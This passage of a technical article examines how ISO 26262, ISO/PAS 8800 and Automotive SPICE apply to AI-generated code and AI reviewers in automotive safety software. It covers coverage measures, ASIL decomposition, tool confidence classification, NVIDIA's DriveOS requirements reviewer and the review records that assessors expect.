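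Semi-formal verification checks a design written in a notation, such as a state diagram, that has strict rules of form but only partly defined meaning. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property always holds. Ansys gives the example of a rule that the throttle must follow the accelerator pedal when cruise control is off. The tool searches all possible states and either proves that the rule holds or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The standard rates formal verification no higher than "recommended", even at ASIL D.

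Teams that generate C code from diagrams may review the diagrams instead of the code if they have evidence that justifies confidence in the generator. Ansys claims this benefit for its own certified generator. Without comparable evidence for a language model, someone has to read the C code it generates.

The three coverage measures show how much of the code the tests exercise. Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques* explains that statement coverage counts the statements that run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Suppose the emergency brake acts only if a collision prediction has persisted for nine frames, the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and the sensor signal is valid. One test in which all three conditions hold runs the braking statement, but branch coverage also requires a test in which the brake stays off.

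MC/DC requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests here, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time, compared with eight to test every combination. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, if coverage is insufficient, the team must add tests or give a rationale.

An AI can easily raise these coverage figures by reading the code and writing a test for every branch. Such tests confirm that the code behaves as written, which may not be what the requirements specify. MathWorks therefore has reviewers check that all the coverage comes from tests linked to requirements.

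### Who has to confirm the work

The rules on how independent an inspector must be are in Part 2 of the standard, which covers safety management, and not in the unit verification table. Part 2 sets out three confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines a key document such as the safety plan, an audit examines the process, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the product achieves functional safety. 42how, a car technology site, notes that the assessor should consider the results of the reviews and audits.

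Part 2 grades independence from I0 to I3. For the functional safety assessment, the grades are:

| ASIL | Is an assessment required? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No rule |
| B | Recommended (I0) | Someone other than the authors of the work |
| C | Required (I2) | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| D | Required (I3) | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

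The assessor does not approve individual code changes. At ASIL D, she may read a sample of the inspection records months after the merge. Stepien's separate rule goes further than these measures by requiring a qualified functional safety engineer to take part in each review at ASIL C and D. The rule is sensible, but a company that adopts it should call it company policy.

The confirmation review of the hazard analysis requires I3 independence whatever the ASIL, even when the analysis produces only QM ratings. This requirement matters for any scheme that ties human control to the ASIL, because an analyst who chooses C2 instead of C3 also lowers the amount of control over every change to that function.

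The standard's closest requirement to Stepien's mandatory approval comes at the end of development. Part 2 requires the release documentation to include the name and signature of the person responsible for the release, but it does not require a signature for each merge.

### From integrity level to level of control

ISO 26262 does not include the three levels of human control, so any mapping to them is partly inference. The table below applies to an ordinary code change and separates what the standard requires from what it recommends. Each row adds to the one above it, except that inspection replaces the walk-through from ASIL B upward.

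| Class | Level | Required | Highly recommended | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM | 1 | Evidence that it cannot disturb ASIL code in the same unit | None | A person reviews the change before the merge |
| ASIL A | 2 | Unit verification and a review of the tests | Walk-through, static analysis, statement coverage | A person approves the change before the merge |
| ASIL B | 2 | No addition | Inspection, boundary tests, branch coverage | The approver is not the person who instructed the AI |
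| ASIL C | 2 | Assessment from outside the team | Semi-formal verification | The approver is qualified in functional safety |
| ASIL D | 2 | Assessment from outside the department | MC/DC, fault injection | The approver also checks the results of the fault injection |

The timing of the approval is inferred in every row. ISO 26262 requires verification of the unit, but a team could merge first and verify afterwards, as long as it finished before the release. The practical reason to approve code before merging it is that other people build on merged code.

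A higher ASIL requires more evidence and independence but doesn't change who chooses the solution, so Level 3 does not appear. Level 3 fits decisions about what the code must do, at every ASIL. These include the hazard ratings, the safety requirements and the rationale for leaving out a recommended method. A refactoring that turns out to change a safety requirement also needs a human decision.

This mapping does not ban AI from writing ASIL B code, although one row of Stepien's decision matrix does. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), from Volvo Cars and two Gothenburg universities, take a similar view to the mapping in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. They write that generated driving code must go through the code reviews, verification and validation that the safety standards prescribe. They use simulation to filter out bad code before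 engineers review it.

### A log message, a distance and a brake command

Suppose an AI tool adds a log message to the emergency brake's control unit, so a workshop can later see when a collision prediction began. A wrong message hurts nobody, so on its own the function is QM and Level 1 is enough. But the code may share memory with the brake. If the AI writes a 40-character message into a 32-character buffer, the last eight characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which could be the frame counter.

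AbsInt, a maker of analysis tools, says freedom from interference is essential for code with different integrity levels to coexist. Engineers must rule out stack overflows and faulty pointers that could corrupt another component's memory. Timing matters too, since a logging function that waits for slow storage can delay the brake. If engineers cannot show freedom from interference, the logging code must meet ASIL D, like the braking code it could disturb.

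The risk also depends on the processor mode. Software in privileged mode has full access to the microcontroller's hardware features, and the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, treats this mode as a higher risk. Level 1 is therefore safe for a log message in its own protected memory area, and the reviewer needs to know where the code will run.

Suppose the team has assigned ASIL B to Stepien's two-second distance function. A single test at 100 km/h runs the function's only statement, and branch coverage is also complete because the function contains no decisions. The coverage report shows 100% even though nobody has tested a negative speed.

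Boundary value analysis, which the standard highly recommends from ASIL B, would find the gap. The tests should include values just inside and just outside the cruise control's limits of 30 and 180 km/h, and some that are clearly invalid, such as −10 km/h. An AI that derives its tests from the code might enter the function's faulty answer, −5.6 metres, as the expected result, and the test would pass. In a Level 2 review, the reviewer reads the code and its test alongside the safety requirements, which call for a fault and a shutdown. The reviewer will see that this function has no way to report a fault, and will have to find out which component does.

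Synopsys gives an emergency braking control unit as an example of ASIL D. In the earlier three-condition decision, if the AI wrote eight frames instead of nine, the four MC/DC tests could achieve complete coverage and still miss the error. If the team used 12 frames for a persistent prediction and two for a brief one, all four tests would pass with either threshold, because 12 is above both and two is below both. A boundary test with exactly eight frames would expose the error.

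Fault injection can show whether such a boundary test is missing. In unit testing, it includes deliberate code changes called mutations. An engineer changes nine to eight in a correct version and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they would not have caught the AI's mistake either. The standard highly recommends fault injection only at ASIL D, but this check takes minutes and would be worth doing for AI-generated code at any ASIL.

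Formal verification would also find the error, by producing a run of eight frames that triggers the brake, but only if someone has written the property from the requirement. If the AI writes the property and again converts 0.3 seconds to eight frames, the tool will prove that the code satisfies the wrong property.

The approver at ASIL D therefore has to inspect the tests and the property as well as the C code. She is still working at Level 2. Whether to shorten the wait from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds would be a Level 3 decision.

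### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Part 9 of the standard covers ASIL decomposition, along with coexistence and dependent failures, as Spyrosoft's *What is ISO 26262?* summarises. Decomposition allows engineers to split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which can meet the requirement by itself. Each element may then have a lower ASIL than the original. The permitted splits follow a simple sum if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4:

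| Original | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D (4) | C + A, B + B, D + QM |
| C (3) | B + A, C + QM |
| B (2) | A + A, B + QM |
| A (1) | A + QM |

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so one half of an evenly split ASIL D requirement is B(D).

To prevent unintended braking, one element could calculate the brake command while another independently checks for an obstacle. The car brakes only if the first element commands it and the second detects an obstacle. Each element can then prevent false braking by itself, and the team can develop both at ASIL B(D). Inspection and branch coverage remain highly recommended for each element, while MC/DC and fault injection drop to recommended. The integration of the two elements and the confirmation measures stay at ASIL D. However, if either element fails to respond to a real obstacle, the car does not brake. The team must rate that failure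 separately in the hazard analysis.

A split into D(D) and QM(D) matters more for the use of AI. An AI could write the complex function that calculates the command, under ordinary quality management, while people write a small ASIL D monitor that blocks false commands. Level 1 might then be enough for much of the code. Stepien's cruise control could use a similar split at ASIL B, with the distance function at QM(B) and the watchdog at B(B), if the watchdog could detect a wrong distance.

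All of this depends on independence, which is a stricter condition than freedom from interference. Two elements that run in separate memory can still fail together from a shared cause. Suppose each element has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both elements have one is one in a million. If one fault in ten is common to both, the chance rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. ISO 26262 does not assign such probabilities to software faults, but it requires an analysis of dependent failures.

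If one language model writes both elements, it is a plausible common cause of failure. It uses the same training data for both, and the engineer may give it the same wording of the requirement. If it wrongly converts 0.3 seconds to eight frames in the brake function, it may do the same in the monitor. Separate chat sessions do not remove this risk, and two versions that look different can still contain the same wrong conversion. An engineer who reviews both may also miss the same mistake in each.

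ISO (2018) lists additional guidance on dependent failure analysis among the changes in the second edition. That edition came out before language models wrote production code, so applying the analysis to a shared model is an inference, though a natural one. A team could have people write the monitor or use a different AI model for it, although models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public code. The team could also have the monitor use a different method, such as reading elapsed time from a clock, which avoids errors in counting frames. Until the team has evidence that the two elements do not share faults, it should keep both at ASIL D.

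### The third edition and ISO/PAS 8800

The 2018 edition is still current. ISO (2026) lists Part 1 of the third edition, the vocabulary, as a second working draft whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026 (stage 20.60). ISO gives the same stage and date for Part 8, which contains the rules on development tools. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, puts the draft international standard in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had put publication in 2027, so the expected date has already slipped.

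The planned changes concern AI as part of the car. UL Solutions expected the new edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, and the Chinese version of the post, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), adds guidance on handling training data. Omnex lists validating machine learning among the gaps the committees still have to close, and gives training data and drifting neural networks as examples. These problems arise in a network that recognises pedestrians, but not in a persistence check in C, whether a person or an AI wrote it. ISO does not publish its working drafts, so the final text may still cover AI-generated code.

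Even then, many projects would not have to follow it. The scope of ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, the draft of Part 7, exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. A brake system that a supplier starts developing in 2027 could stay under the 2018 rules throughout.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a publicly available specification (PAS) that deals with safety risks from AI elements in the vehicle. Its scope excludes specific guidance for software tools that use AI. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, likewise assigns ISO 26262 to hardware and software malfunctions and ISO/PAS 8800 to AI functions. The specification therefore covers a neural network that detects pedestrians for the emergency brake, but not a language model that writes the brake's C code on a developer's computer. Under ISO 26262, that model is a development tool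 subject to Part 8, and its code has to pass the same verification as any other code under Part 6.

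## NVIDIA's requirements reviewer and the classification of AI tools

Under clause 11 of Part 8, engineers classify a development tool for a particular use, and the class determines how much evidence they need before they rely on its output. The classification takes human checks on that output into account, so a team that changes the level of human control may also change the tool's class. Stepien leaves this connection implicit in the three levels. Two NVIDIA engineers made it clear in June 2026 when they explained how they expect to classify an AI that reviews requirements but cannot edit them.

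### Impact, detection and confidence

The classification combines two ratings, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines. Tool impact (TI) depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Engineers choose TI1 if they can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection (TD) expresses their confidence that some measure will prevent or detect the wrong output. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for everything else. Together the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

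| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A team may use a TCL1 tool without further proof but must, as Siemens notes, qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool. ISO 26262 offers four methods: showing a record of successful use, evaluating how the vendor developed the tool, validating the tool by testing, and developing it to a safety standard. The ASIL affects only the choice among these methods. For a TCL3 tool, the standard recommends the last two over the first two at ASIL C and D, and for a TCL2 tool only at ASIL D.

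According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a tool also reaches TCL1 if the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect all its potential errors. A tool can therefore be TCL1 without being accurate. A code generator that gets one function in three wrong could be TCL1 in a team that reliably catches the wrong ones, while a much better generator would be TCL3 if nobody checked its code.

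The aim of classifying a tool is to give it an accurate class for its specific use, even if that means more work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Understanding how to assess tool confidence levels for ISO 26262* corrects some chip designers' belief that every tool has to be TCL1.

### An AI that reviews requirements for DriveOS

DriveOS is NVIDIA's operating system for computers in cars. NVIDIA says that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, certified version 6.0 to ASIL D. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI reviewer for DriveOS's software requirements. Di Miscio and Saracino presented it at a London workshop of ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems.

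The tool is called DCCC-SRS, which stands for decomposition, correctness, completeness, consistency and software requirements specification. The tool breaks the requirements into small units, checks them and reports possible defects to an engineer. A consistency check should find contradictions like the one in Stepien's cruise control requirement, which sets a minimum gap of two seconds but lets the driver choose 1.5.

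Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool by the amount of work that manual review would take. Thousands of documents and other work products give tens of millions of pairs to compare, which they estimate would take tens of thousands of engineering days. By these rough figures, an engineer would compare about 1,000 pairs a day, spending about half a minute on each, so the estimate seems to depend on most pairs needing only a glance.

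They divide the tool's operation into eight phases and separate the ordinary software from the parts that involve a language model.

| Phase | What happens | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service starts and loads its configuration | Deterministic |
| 2 | It receives a task and validates the request | Deterministic |
| 3 | It retrieves the input from a knowledge base | Deterministic |
| 4 | It prepares the text for a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning | Hybrid |
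| 5 | It combines the input data | Hybrid |
| 6 | Specialised AI agents analyse the requirements in several stages | Mostly language model |
| 7 | It converts the results to a fixed format and stores them | Deterministic |
| 8 | It writes the results and review records to an analytics database | Deterministic |

The purpose of the breakdown is to find out where an error could arise and whether it could reach the output. The presenters list four risks:

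| Risk | Phase | Possible consequence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input | 3 | Unintelligible content, false alarms or missed defects | Prevention by the user and the input tool, detection in DCCC-SRS |
| R2: malformed output | 8 | A flipped flag turns a defect into a pass, or the reverse | Prevention by the user and at the interface, detection in the database tool |
| R3: false positive | 6 | An engineer misreads the finding and does needless or harmful rework | Mitigation in the tool, workflow rules, later activities |
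| R4: false negative | 6 | A defect stays hidden until late in development | Mitigation in the tool, workflow rules, later activities |

R4 is the hardest to defend against because an overlooked defect leaves no trace in the output, whereas a program can detect a malformed record. Suppose the requirement for the emergency brake specifies 0.03 seconds instead of 0.3, and the AI reports no problem. Engineers then derive both the code and its tests from the wrong number, so the tests pass. The brake reacts to a false prediction that lasts only two frames, and the team may not notice the error until they drive the car.

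The list has no separate risk for phases 4 and 5. If the search fails to retrieve one of two contradictory requirements, the agents in phase 6 cannot find the contradiction. An engineer would see this as a missed defect and might replace the language model even though the search was at fault.

### The expected class and where its labels come from

Di Miscio and Saracino expect the following result:

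| Rating | Expected value | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool usage | AI-TU1 | The AI affects safety only indirectly, since it cannot change requirements on its own |
| Tool impact | TI2 | It could introduce or mask errors in safety-related requirements |
| Tool error detection | TD1 | Design measures, input and output checks, workflow rules and later activities work together |
| Tool confidence level | TCL1 | This follows from TI2 and TD1 |

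A tool that cannot edit anything can still warrant a TI2 rating, because it can contribute to an accident by failing to detect an error. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* treats both introducing errors and failing to detect them as tool risks.

The table records the presenters' expectations, not an assessor's verdict. An assessor would probably examine TD1 most closely, because a downgrade to TD2 would make the tool TCL2 and require qualification. The presentation gives no figure for how many defects the AI misses, but it describes how NVIDIA wants to measure quality, with a "golden" data set of reference answers and several kinds of score. One of these, ROUGE, counts the words two texts share, so it would rate "at least 0.3 seconds" and "at most 0.3 seconds" as nearly identical. The presenters therefore want additional measures that account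 for meaning.

They also require that engineers not use the tool's findings as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. The findings may support a claim that human review, with help from the tool, has validated the requirements. This condition protects the TD1 rating, because dropping human review would remove one of the measures that catch the AI's mistakes.

Charrier (2026) took a more cautious position at the workshop, arguing in *AI-Based Tooling* that probabilistic output fits poorly with qualification procedures designed for predictable tools, and that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. ELISA summed up his position as using AI without claiming credit for its output. NVIDIA's engineers claim some credit for their tool's output by using it as supporting evidence.

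The label AI-TU1 does not come from ISO 26262, and Di Miscio and Saracino do not name its source. The most likely source is the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. Appendix C of the draft covers the classification and qualification of AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), the slides for the discussion after NVIDIA's talk. The scope of Part 1 includes AI that helps design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Neither the slides nor the project page contains the label, so NVIDIA may have coined it.

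Existing ISO and IEC guidance also has usage levels, but with different names. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes six, from A1 (AI that makes automated decisions in a safety system) to D (AI that cannot affect the safety function). It also lists ISO/IEC TS 22440 as still under development. A supplier therefore cannot yet cite AI-TU1 as an established class, but the TCL1 result follows from TI and TD alone.

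### How the level of control changes the class

Suppose a language model works on the emergency brake's persistence check, which is ASIL D. A wrong frame count could cause false braking, so the model is TI2 whichever level of human control the team chooses. Its TD rating depends on what the team does with the output. The ratings below are illustrative because ISO 26262 sets no percentages for high or medium confidence.

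| Level | Arrangement | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The AI proposes two designs and states the delay of each; an engineer measures the delays, then chooses | TD1 | TCL1 |
| 3 | The engineer chooses on the basis of the AI's figures alone | TD3 | TCL3 |
| 2 | The approver compares the code with the requirement, and a colleague writes the boundary tests without the AI | TD1 | TCL1 |
| 2 | The approver reads the code, but the AI writes the tests | TD2 | TCL2 |
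| 1 | Someone reads the code at some point after the merge, and the AI writes the tests | TD3 | TCL3 |

A team that moves from the stricter Level 2 arrangement to Level 1 might use the same model and prompts and get the same code. The tool would still go from TCL1 to TCL3, and the team would have to qualify it or restore the checks. The two Level 3 rows show that a higher level of control does not guarantee a better class. Stepien's sensor-fusion example, with its unchecked accuracy figures, would fall in the second Level 3 row.

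Later review does not always raise the TCL. If a colleague has written a test with exactly eight frames and the code must pass it before release, the team will catch that mistake even if the reviewer reads the code late. But the test covers only the errors its author thought of.

When the review must take place also depends on how a company interprets detection. The definitions of TD don't require detection before the merge. *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, an article from the engineering consultancy LHP, is stricter and bases the rating on the likelihood that the workflow detects an error before integration. A review after the merge counts towards the TD rating only under the looser interpretation, and only if the team ensures that the review takes place before the release.

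Even approval before merging may not justify TCL1. The handbook chapter *Tool Qualification for AI* classifies AI code formatting with human review as TCL1, but code generators as TCL2, even when static analysis and code review follow. According to the chapter, a TCL1 tool also needs a new assessment if its context of use changes. Moving from approval before merging to review afterwards is such a change, even if the software stays the same.

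Teams have a strong incentive to seek TCL1 because qualifying a language model is difficult. Test results apply to the version tested, and LHP warns that a prompt template qualified with one model version is not automatically qualified with the next. A team can avoid this work by relying on human review to catch the errors. The approver's reading then both protects the product and justifies the tool's class. If she starts approving code without reading it, the product loses that protection and the tool's TCL1 classification is no longer justified, even though it remains in the report.

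Railway engineers face a similar problem under EN 50716, their software standard. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking data in the European train control system and a plan to add language models to it. Under the plan, a person must review each item a model writes before the project keeps it, and can reject it and have it redone. The tool-qualification argument depends on this rule, which corresponds to Level 2 and explicitly specifies when the review must happen.

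The table that gives the TCL does not include the ASIL, so the same generator could be TCL3 for both ASIL A and ASIL D code. For QM code, the team may be able to argue for TI1, which gives TCL1 however late the review happens. If the hill-hold function runs in its own protected memory and cannot disturb the brake, for example, a mistake in it cannot violate a safety requirement. Tool classification therefore supports Level 1 for isolated QM code. From ASIL A upwards, a team that wants Level 1 has to show what else will catch the errors.

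### Reviewers before generators

NVIDIA's engineers want to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators. An AI reviewer checks people's work and leaves every change to them. It can make an engineer overconfident, but it cannot put a new error into a requirement itself. Once it works well, it can also check what an AI generator produces, with a person supervising both. Di Miscio and Saracino would allow generation only "after review becomes boringly reliable", but they give no figure for how reliable it must be.

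The presenters tune the reviewer for high recall, the share of real defects that it finds, and accept lower precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a specification has 10,000 requirements, of which 100 are defective. A reviewer with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If it also flags 10% of the sound requirements, it raises 990 false alarms, and only one alarm in 12 is correct. The presenters think an unnecessary second look takes little effort, and they hope to reduce the false alarms by having several models vote, among other methods. But engineers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

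AI reviewers of hardware designs show the same imbalance. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark with bugs confirmed by simulation, they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Requirements are harder to judge, because no simulator can check whether a requirement matches what the customer needs.

The presenters also warn that false negatives lead to complacency. When the AI reports nothing, an engineer may assume that the requirement is sound and read it less carefully. In the same specification, suppose engineers working alone find 80 of the 100 defects. If they keep reading as carefully as before and the AI finds 90% of what they miss, the total rises to 98. If they stop reading and only check what the AI flags, the total is 90, which is still better than working alone. With a recall of 70%, the totals are 94 and 70, so a team that relied entirely on the AI would find fewer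 defects than engineers working alone. NVIDIA's plan therefore depends on the tool's recall and on how carefully people still read, a question that studies of human reviewers address directly.

LHP recommends nearly the opposite order. It would let AI draft requirements and documentation early in development, where a person can check the result against an existing source, and keep it out of verification until the company has qualified that use separately. But LHP accepts AI as a first screen for missing traceability links, and NVIDIA's reviewer adds to human review without replacing it, so the two positions are closer than the difference in order suggests. The disagreement becomes serious when an AI reviews another AI's work. LHP expects assessors to reject AI-generated tests as verification of AI-generated code, and an AI review of AI-written requirements is open to the same objection unless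 a person still reads the requirements in full.

Stepien's model does not specify an order for adopting AI tools. A team can let an AI generate code at Level 2 from the first day, and his decision matrix lists AI code review as one more kind of work. Zinovyeva and colleagues describe an assistant at AUMOVIO that likewise offers generation and verification together. A company could use both Stepien's levels, to define who controls a piece of work, and NVIDIA's sequence, to decide when a team has enough experience to hand that work to an AI. It could start with an AI that comments on human-written requirements, count what the AI misses, and allow generation at Level 2 once the results are good enough.

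Those results would be based on human mistakes, however. A language model makes different mistakes, and a reviewer built on a similar model may make the same ones and so fail to catch them, even if it has done well on human work. The company needs to test the reviewer on AI-written requirements and code with known defects before relying on it to catch errors in AI-generated work.

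## How Automotive SPICE assessors treat AI-assisted work

Tool classification under ISO 26262 deals with whether a tool's errors can reach the car. A carmaker may also send an Automotive SPICE assessor to judge how a supplier's engineers work. The assessor interviews the engineers, examines samples of their documents and code, and rates each process as not, partially, largely or fully achieved (N, P, L or F). These ratings determine a capability level, which is separate from the three levels of human control. At capability level 1 the process produces the results it should, and at capability level 2 the team also plans the work, reviews the results and controls their versions.

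### The VDA's chapter on AI assistance

The German car industry association, the VDA, publishes rating guidelines for Automotive SPICE assessors. In March 2026 it released a draft third edition, the VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026), with a new chapter called "AI assistance in development". Harman (2026) reported for the responsible working group in *Automotive SPICE 4.1* that the review had ended on 12 May with about 300 comments and that further changes were possible. The final edition, the VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026), is dated July and costs €70. Its shop description does not mention the AI chapter, so it is unclear whether the comments changed it. A supplier should check the March wording against the final edition before relying on it.

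The draft neither bans nor recommends AI tools. Automotive SPICE defines what a process must achieve and leaves the method to the company, and the VDA treats the use of AI as a choice of method. In its example, a developer has an AI tool write the source code, then reviews and corrects the code to match the detailed design and the coding guidelines. The assessor spot-checks the code, and if she finds no deviations, the use of AI does not lower the rating.

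The VDA justifies the review by claiming that current tools produce poor output as often as good. It gives no measurements, and the ratio surely depends on the model and the task. It calls for "additional manual verification", but lets the company choose manual review, test-driven development or any other approach, as long as it handles the risks with "clear criteria". *What's Changing in Automotive SPICE*, a summary by the consultancy Omnex, describes a stricter rule, in which the VDA requires a review before acceptance. The example in the VDA's draft supports that reading, but the draft's general rule does not.

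Writing tests before code, as in test-driven development, gives little protection if an AI writes both. Elsewhere in its guidelines, the VDA makes it harder to rely on tests alone. It wants engineers to verify code against the detailed design, because checking code against itself only proves that it works as programmed. It also tells assessors to mark down quality assurance that includes no form of review. A supplier without reviews would lose marks for its quality assurance process but could still get a good rating for its coding process.

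The chapter has no rating rules of its own and does not tie the amount of review to the ASIL. The ASIL matters mainly in the choice of samples, which should cover every ASIL in the project. A supplier could still write its own rule, for example that a safety engineer must approve AI-written ASIL D code before it is merged, and present it as its "clear criteria". The assessor could then check whether the engineers follow it. The three-level model could be used as such a rule if the company first decided which level applies when the kind of task and the ASIL lead to different levels.

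An assessor may also give separate ratings to two ways of working, such as writing code by hand and generating it from diagrams. AI-written code seems a natural third case. She must then average the ratings, counting N as 0, P as 1, L as 2 and F as 3. If a supplier gets a P for AI-written code and an F for hand-written code, the average is 2, or L. Even if AI-written code has 70% of the weight, the average is 1.6, which rounds up to L. The overall rating can therefore hide a poor rating for AI-written code. The VDA does allow extra weight for parts with a higher ISO 26262 risk class, and the separate ratings stay in the assessment report.

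### Prompts, versions and review records

According to the VDA, AI tools may affect configuration management, which controls the versions of everything the team needs to build the product. Assessors may look for prompts under version control, a list of approved AI tools, and records of the model versions and settings. Under the guidelines, an ordinary development tool usually needs only a record of its version. The VDA expects more for AI tools because their behaviour changes over time.

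If a tester finds the eight-frame error, engineers can use these records to identify the model and prompt that produced it, then search for other functions where the same combination converted seconds into frames. Without the records, they would have to check every conversion in the program.

*AI & ASPICE* (Freitas and Pullabhotla, 2025), a webinar by two consultants at AUMOVIO's engineering services business, listed repeatability among assessors' concerns, meaning that the same input and tool version should give the same output. The consultants also wanted companies to keep enough information to generate an output again. This may not be possible, because a language model can give different outputs even with identical settings, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version by the time of the assessment. The requirement also seems stricter than necessary for source code, since nobody can regenerate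 a human programmer's code from her instructions either. If the team stores the AI's output and every later change, the assessor can examine the code that went into the product.

The rules for review records apply at capability level 2 and are the same for human and AI work. The team has to be able to show:

- the item reviewed and its version
- the date, and the reviewers' names and roles
- the method and any approval criteria
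- the findings, unless the team resolved them on the spot
- the result, such as passed or conditionally passed

The team doesn't need a separate form if it can demonstrate all of this in another way. An approval in GitLab records a name and a date, but not the method or the findings. If the version, the findings or the method is missing, or if findings remain unresolved, the assessor may rate this practice no higher than P. Stepien's checklist lets a reviewer approve code and leave minor faults for the next iteration, so a team that uses this verdict has to track those faults until someone fixes them.

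AI also makes it easy to produce missing documents in the week before an assessment. The VDA tells assessors to check each document's history and to disregard any document that first appeared shortly before the assessment, unless there is a plausible reason. A design description with a single version, created after months of coding, would probably fail this check even if the AI wrote it well.

### The three levels in an assessment

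Level 2 is closest to the VDA's example, but in the example the developer who used the AI also reviews its code. Under the VDA's quality assurance rules, authors may not be the only people who check their own work. The draft does not specify whether the AI or the developer counts as the author. The developer's review satisfies the rule if the author is the AI, but somebody else has to check the code if the developer counts as its author because he is responsible for it. Appointing a second person as approver satisfies both interpretations, and from ASIL B upwards there is already a good safety reason to do so.

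At Level 3, the assessor needs a record of the decision and its basis. Freitas and Pullabhotla expect project managers to document what they decided based on AI input, and the same makes sense for architects. In Stepien's sensor-fusion example, an assessor could ask where the 95% accuracy figure came from. The engineer could answer with a test report, but a saved chat with the AI would show only that the engineer had received the figure.

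Whether Level 1 passes an assessment depends on when the team accepts the AI's output. Most teams would regard the merge as acceptance. If Omnex is right that review must come before acceptance, Level 1 can pass only if the team reviews the code before merging it.

The draft is more flexible because it doesn't specify when the review must happen, and Automotive SPICE does not prescribe an order of activities. Teams may also require different amounts of review for different branches, which are parallel versions of the code. An AI could therefore put reformatted code into a development branch without prior review, as long as someone reviewed it before it entered the release branch. Assessors might even accept a review after the final merge if the team set a deadline that fell before the release and could show that it had met that deadline. Reviewing code whenever somebody has time would not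 meet any clear criterion.

### Who writes the tests and who reviews them

In December 2025, Freitas and Pullabhotla asked their audience whether a company could name "AI" as a role in a process. They gave two options for a software test specification. Either the AI writes it and a tester reviews it, or the tester writes it and the AI reviews it. They insisted that a person must be accountable in either case, but their slides leave the choice open.

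The table below applies the VDA's rules to both options. The questions are examples of what an assessor might ask.

| | AI writes, tester reviews | Tester writes, AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | The tester approves tests she has not understood | The AI overlooks a missing test |
| Question | Why are these tests enough for this requirement? | Which findings did you reject, and who released the specification? |
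| Record | The AI's draft, the released version, the findings, the reviewer's name, the prompt and the model version | The AI's report, a person's verdict on each finding, results on documents with known defects, the name of the person who released it |

Suppose the AI writes two tests for the persistence check, one with two frames and one with 12. Both link to the right requirement, and both pass even if the code counts to eight instead of nine. Comparing the draft with the released version would show whether the tester added a case with eight frames. If she changed nothing, the assessor can't tell from the files whether she checked the tests carefully or only approved them. To find out, the assessor can use a method from the VDA, in which the engineer explains the detailed design and the assessor compares the tests with that explanation. A tester who explains that 0.3 seconds requires nine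 frames should notice that nobody has tested eight.

In the reverse arrangement, the tester understands the specification because she wrote it, but if only the AI reviews it, no second person has seen it. An AI review that reports no defects does not satisfy the VDA's rule about authors checking their own work, unless an assessor accepts software as the second reviewer. Freitas and Pullabhotla describe the same arrangement for a detailed design and list a human unit tester alongside the AI reviewer. The reverse arrangement therefore needs two people, while one is arguably enough for the first.

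A separate, non-binding VDA volume, *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (March 2026), shows what evidence an AI reviewer could leave when it reviews development documents such as software requirements. The AI may only make suggestions and must cite the quality criterion behind each one. For instance, it might flag a requirement as not testable because it lacks a measurable condition. A quality engineer confirms, adjusts or rejects each suggestion and alone decides on the release. The team stores every report with the time, the system version and the engineer's release note. Letting the AI release documents by itself would count as a fundamental change and require a new approval of the whole system.

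The VDA also wants teams to measure how often the AI agrees with expert reviewers and to test it on documents with known defects. Agreement is informative only if the experts decide before they see the AI's suggestions, because an engineer who copies the AI will always agree with it. Testing on documents with known defects is a better check because the team can count the defects the AI misses.

Freitas and Pullabhotla also considered an arrangement in which one AI agent creates the detailed design, a second reviews it and a software developer monitors both. They asked what monitoring would involve and how the agents would get feedback from the safety manager or the unit tester. An assessor could ask the developer which designs he had opened and which he had stopped. If he had no record of either, his name in the process description would show who was accountable, but not that anyone had reviewed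 the design.

### Five levels of AI autonomy

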